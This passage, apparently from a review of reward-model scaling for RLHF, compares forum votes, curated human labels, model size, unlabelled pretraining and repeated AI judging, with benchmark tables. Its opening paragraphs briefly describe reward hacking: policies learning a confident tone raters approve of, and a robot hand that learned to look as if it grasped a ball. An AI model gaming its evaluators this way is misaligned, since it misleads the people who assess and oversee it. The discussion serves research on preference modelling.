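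For stories or advice, the only comparable check is to ask people again, which is slow, especially when they disagree. If a policy's win rate against an earlier version falls from 50% to 45%, it takes about 400 comparisons for the drop to reach twice its standard error. The 80 comparisons in the story experiment had a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

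New human judgements may also repeat the mistakes in the training labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is usually both the training signal and the test, so failures in the two will be correlated. Readers who are easily impressed by a confident tone, for example, will also approve of a policy that has learned to use one. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that a gold evaluator can reveal a gap between a preference model and its labels, but not between the labels and what people really want. As an example of the second gap, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

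New comparisons of the policy's latest answers can still reduce the first kind of gap. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new preference model for each, adds βd ln k to the gain. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, that the rounds' distances add up to d, and that the labels in every round are right. A developer cannot check the last assumption when the task is a matter of taste.

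## What should builders scale: data, labels, model size or computation?

A developer who wants a better preference model can collect more comparisons, label them more carefully, train a larger model, or use more computation for each judgement. Hardly any study compares all four options, but several projects report results on the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The benchmark has an objective half, the five correctness sets, and a subjective half, the Chatbot Arena votes.

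### Cheap votes before human labels

Forum votes are almost free, but some forums are much more useful than others. When Wang and colleagues compared three sites, StackExchange gave the best results on all five benchmarks. Quora came second on Arena votes, but Reddit came second on correctness (59.4% against Quora's 57.7%) and on RewardBench (77.0% against 69.0%).

The StackExchange model did better than ArmoRM, an existing open preference model with 8 billion parameters, on Arena votes (62.8% against 60.2%) and RMB (76.7% against 72.3%), but worse on correctness (62.1% against 64.3%) and RewardBench (84.4% against 89.8%). A model may therefore learn most of what it can from forum votes about other people's judgements early in training. That would fit the long training runs, where the subjective results soon stopped improving.

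Few developers would use a forum model as it is. More realistically, they would train on forum votes first, then fine-tune on a smaller set of purpose-made labels. Wang and colleagues tried this with the three public datasets mentioned earlier. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy over models that skipped the forum stage, after style control.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena votes, 7 billion | Correctness, 7 billion | Arena votes, 72 billion | Correctness, 72 billion |
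|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.9 | +5.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

The larger model benefits more on correctness than on Arena votes, and the benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming tasks, it falls from 8.3 points to 4.4 and then to 0.1. The smaller model's results are less consistent. Its gain on correctness stays at about one point with every dataset, but its gain on RewardBench's reasoning questions falls from 8.4 points to 0.9.

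The same results show how many purpose-made labels the forum votes can replace. With the forum stage and only 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model matched 66.7% of Arena votes and scored 70.8% on correctness. Both scores beat those from 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without the forum stage (65.1% and 68.0%), but not those from 800,000 RLHFlow pairs (68.1% and 73.5%). The three datasets also differ in how they were labelled. Wang and colleagues call them all human preference datasets, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites UltraFeedback and RLHFlow as examples of data labelled by language models.

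Wang and colleagues fine-tuned snapshots of the 72-billion-parameter model taken after 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs. The first 5 million pairs brought substantial gains and accounted for most of the benefit. Correctness then improved fairly steadily, while the subjective measures fluctuated a lot, though more forum data generally gave better results.

Fine-tuning can also reverse some of the gains from training on votes. The forum models scored about 90% on OffsetBias, one of the adversarial sets. After fine-tuning on RLHFlow, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 87.5%. A developer who follows this plan should repeat the adversarial tests after the last stage of training.

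### A better policy for creative writing

Wang and colleagues also used the forum model in Alibaba's reinforcement learning. They trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on the company's preference data, one starting from the forum model and the other from an ordinary language model. They then used each preference model to train the same policy, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ.

| In-house test | Without the forum stage | With the forum stage |
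|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |

Creative writing improved by 4.6 points, twice as much as mathematics. This is some evidence against the claim that subjective performance does not scale, since creative writing is among the most subjective skills these tests measure.

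The two findings can both be right. The flat curves show how well a model trained only on forum votes predicts other raters' choices. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the model also learned from the company's own preference data, which could have corrected for the forum voters' tastes.

The experiment also compares 15 million votes with none, so it can't show whether the last 12 million helped. The whole gain in creative writing might have come from the first 3 million, before the subjective curves flattened. The tests follow the Arena Hard method, in which an AI judge compares answers, so even the result for code is a judge's opinion and not a pass rate. With one run of each kind and no error bars, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

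### Paying for better labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* takes the opposite approach and puts the effort into deciding which labels to trust. Its developers pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. A language model describes each pair. It notes the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular case.
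2. People verify some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts and have code run to see whether it works. They may consult language models, but the final judgement is theirs.
3. The developers train a preference model on pairs that AI systems have labelled, test it on the pairs that people verified, and look for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong.
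4. Several language models label those new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage needed no people. One of its filters kept a pair only if its label agreed with a preference model trained on the human-verified data, and with either the AI judges or the best model from the first stage. As with the filtering of forum votes described earlier, the remaining labels partly reflect the filter's biases, but this filter was trained on labels that people had checked.

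The developers tested the value of this curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.8% of the early version, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Even the rejected pairs were useful once the developers reversed their labels. Because these experiments report only average scores, they don't show whether curation helps more with objective or subjective preferences.

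The project's best-known claim is that its 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one on average. The smaller model averaged 75.2% over seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. It did better on Arena votes (67.6% against 64.2%) and correctness (70.5% against 64.4%), but much worse on RewardBench 2 (68.3% against 76.5%).

This comparison strongly supports using better data, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant, because the two models learned from different pairs and the developers trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters on their own pairs. The Qwen versions they trained improved with size, gaining 5.3 points on Arena votes and 6.8 on correctness between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. With this training data, model size helped almost as much on the subjective half of the benchmark as on the objective half. Larger models may also be harder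 to exploit, since Wu and colleagues report less over-optimisation with larger image preference models.

The choice of underlying language model mattered too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same 26 million pairs as the Qwen versions, matched 77.3% of Arena votes, compared with 70.6% for the Qwen model of that size. An experimental version that also used the reversed pairs matched 79.8%. If those figures are sound, these votes are considerably more predictable than the Qwen result suggests. But a gap of almost 7 points between two models of the same size is surprisingly large, so a developer should rule out overlap between the test votes and the public training data before relying on it.

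### Learning without human labels

Two projects avoid the cost of labels by training on a task that needs none. For their POLAR models, Dou and colleagues fitted a power law for computation as well as the one for model size described earlier:

L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

Here C is the computation used in training. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 8%, and the fit explains 99.1% of the variation. Like the law for model size, this law describes how well a model recognises which answers have the same source, and readers don't choose between poems on that basis.

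The pre-training still seems useful, and more so for training policies than for predicting preferences. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter models predicted preferences about equally well, but each of four policies scored 0.6 to 3.6 points higher, averaged over 20 benchmarks, when reinforcement learning used the larger model. When Dou and colleagues skipped the pre-training and used only the later human rankings, the resulting model was still competitive at predicting preferences, but the policy trained with it averaged 60.8 instead of 63.2. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following, so they provide little evidence about taste.

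POLAR's most striking result on subjective preferences is in creative writing, where it matched 85.5% of the rankings, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier model. As on the science prompts, POLAR had an advantage because it was the only model trained to use a reference answer. A good reference answer may therefore help a lot when nobody can state the criteria, but someone has to supply one for every prompt.

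In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut text from web pages about mathematics into passages and split each passage in two. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to train the model to score each first half's true continuation above the continuations from other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons without any labels.

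After 11 million tokens of training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained as much as 7.7 points on RewardBench 2. It gained 16.1 points on mathematics questions, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the other categories. These gains depended on making the wrong continuations harder to spot. When the researchers split text only between sentences, which in practice left batches of unrelated passages, the average gain was 0.8 points. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they are peak gains during training, and the researchers used the same benchmark to identify the peak.

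Fan and colleagues plot improvement against the number of tokens but do not fit a scaling law. Such a law would describe how well a model recognises which text belongs together. That skill overlaps with judging mathematics, where a wrong step often doesn't follow from the previous one. It probably overlaps less with judging whether a joke is funny.

Training on web text also contributed little to their policy-training results. A 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% on the MATH benchmark when the web-trained model supplied its scores, about as much as with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model (41.9%). But the first model raised the policy to 39.9% even without the web-text training, so the web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points.

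### More computation for each judgement

An ordinary preference model gives an answer the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. A generative judge can reach different conclusions on different attempts, and a developer can combine them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. For each prompt, the judge writes principles for assessing the answers, then a critique based on them, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. It does this up to 32 times, with the answers in shuffled order, and adds up each answer's scores. In a more elaborate version, a second model rates how reliable each critique is, and only the scores from the higher-rated half count.

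The table compares the gains from repeated judging with those from a larger model. J1 is another family of judges that write out their reasoning, and its figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Change | Arena votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion: 32 judgements instead of one | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| The same, counting only the better-rated half | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| J1, 8 billion: majority of 32 judgements | +0.3 | +2.7 |
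| J1, 70 billion: majority of 32 judgements | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| J1: 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion | +6.0 | +13.7 |
| Skywork Qwen models: 8 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion | +5.3 | +6.8 |

Simple voting adds less than a point on the subjective half, while a larger model adds 5 or 6. This is roughly as expected, because voting removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent biases. If a judge picks the longer answer on most attempts, the majority vote will pick it too. Raychev and colleagues also found only modest gains from voting among judges of short stories.

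Liu and colleagues describe a more favourable trade on RewardBench, where 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one judgement from a model with 671 billion parameters. Their own comparisons also show that the choice of benchmark matters. They trained an ordinary single-score model from the same language model on compatible data. In one pass per answer, it matched 68.3% of Arena votes and scored 66.7% on correctness, better than DeepSeek-GRM's 67.2% and 63.2% with 32 filtered judgements. On RMB the order reversed, with 57.9% for the single-score model and 70.3% for DeepSeek-GRM. (Scores from different projects are not safely comparable. Liu and colleagues give GPT-4o 57.6% on the correctness sets, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives it 67.1%.)

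Longer reasoning is another way to use more computation, and its value depends on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for OpenAI's o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions.

| Type of question | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| Code | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 83.4% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
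| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |

The scores for code are multiples of 1/42, so that row is probably based on only 42 pairs. The pattern still makes sense, because thinking longer can help a judge work out whether a program is correct but can't supply a fact the judge never learned. On the knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork scored 76.6% without writing any reasoning.

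The evidence for longer reasoning is weaker on subjective questions. RM-R1, a judge with 32 billion parameters, comes in two versions. The one built on a language model already trained to reason at length scored higher on RM-Bench, which includes code and mathematics (83.9% against 79.1%), but lower on RMB, where GPT-4 did most of the labelling (69.8% against 73.0%). Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, on 300 RewardBench questions, and it did worse than a fine-tuned judge with 236 billion parameters. Training a policy also requires many thousands of judgements, so longer reasoning adds a lot of computation, and policies trained with judges that reason first did not usually write better stories.

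### What programmatic checks leave over

For many tasks with right answers, developers can now train a policy without a preference model. A program compares the final answer with a known result or runs a set of tests, and the policy earns a reward only if its answer passes, so polite wording and neat formatting don't affect the reward. Wang and colleagues describe how such rules have replaced preference models in much of mathematics and code, while developers increasingly check facts by looking them up and other answers by comparing them with a reference. In their view, preference models therefore remain indispensable mainly in subjective areas.

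*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that checks need a human contribution for every task, in the form of an answer or a test suite. A preference model instead turns people's judgements into an evaluator that developers can reuse on new tasks without writing new answer keys.

Simple rules can also fail on questions that have right answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained policies with a rule-based reward. On questions from many subjects, accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 examples to 16.9% with 100,000. On mathematics, it rose from 58.2% to 63.1% with 60,000 examples, then fell to 51.7%. When a learned model gave a yes-or-no verdict instead, accuracy on the many-subject questions was 30.8% with 20,000 examples and 32.4% with 40,000. One likely reason for the difference is that a fixed rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording,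 which is a bigger problem in history than in arithmetic. Because its verdict is binary, the learned model is closer to a flexible checker than to a preference model.

The clearest trend in *WorldPM*, the 72-billion-parameter model's steady improvement on objective tests, has less practical value as direct checks of answers become more common. A developer who has an answer key during training has little use for a preference model that is right 75% of the time. The improvement still matters when no key exists, such as when a user asks a new mathematics question and the system has to choose among 16 solutions it has written.

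### How to spend a labelling budget

For preference models used mainly on subjective tasks, the main concern is the quality of human judgements. Wang and colleagues argue that progress on these tasks depends more on better annotation and preference modelling than on additional forum data. They also suggest relying on people's natural choices instead of deliberate labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that deliberate labelling works well when it is done carefully. Its developers had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then measured the effect on a starting model that averaged 71.0%.

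| What the annotators had | Average score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4% | +0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1% | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2% | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance. The last gain is too large to be chance. In a related test, labels from language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points.

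This suggests that a careful judgement can be worth several quick ones. Suppose raters pick the better answer 65% of the time at a glance and 80% after checking. By the earlier rule of thumb for noisy labels, the number of labels needed depends on the square of the majority's lead over an even split. One checked label is then worth four quick ones, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than four times as long.

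Hiring more raters for each pair is usually a worse use of money than labeling new pairs. With three raters who are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time. By the same rule, the majority label is worth 2.1 single labels but costs three times as much. With raters who are right 80% of the time, it is worth only 1.7. So for training, a developer should generally prefer new pairs with one label each, provided that new prompts and answers are cheap and the model can learn from many similar pairs.

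Published experiments don't seem to have tested this trade-off on an equal budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for example, added data by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons for each one. Repeated labels also have uses that the arithmetic leaves out. They show which pairs people disagree about, and a test set needs them because errors in test labels don't average out of a model's score. A sensible compromise is to label most training pairs once and collect repeated labels for the test set and for pairs where the model's prediction differs from the first rater's label.

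Written criteria help AI judges as well as people, though how much they help depends on who writes them. Liu and colleagues compared language models judging with no principles, with principles the model wrote itself, and with a filtered selection of principles written by GPT-4o. On a set of subtly flawed answers, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%, in that order. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8%, so its own unfiltered principles didn't help. The filtered scores are optimistic because the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right verdict, which requires knowing the verdict in advance.

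On matters of taste, criteria can also change what the labels measure. Telling raters to prefer concise answers will make them agree more, and a preference model trained on their choices will look more accurate. But the model will have learned the preference of whoever wrote the instruction. Criteria are safest when they draw attention to something raters would care about anyway but might miss, such as a program that doesn't run.

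A rater's written explanation reveals more about their reasons than a choice alone. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a judge to produce critiques similar to those people wrote, so that it can't earn full credit by picking the right answer for the wrong reason. Good critiques are difficult and expensive to collect, and the automatic measure of similarity is only about 86% accurate. The paper doesn't settle whether human critiques are necessary.
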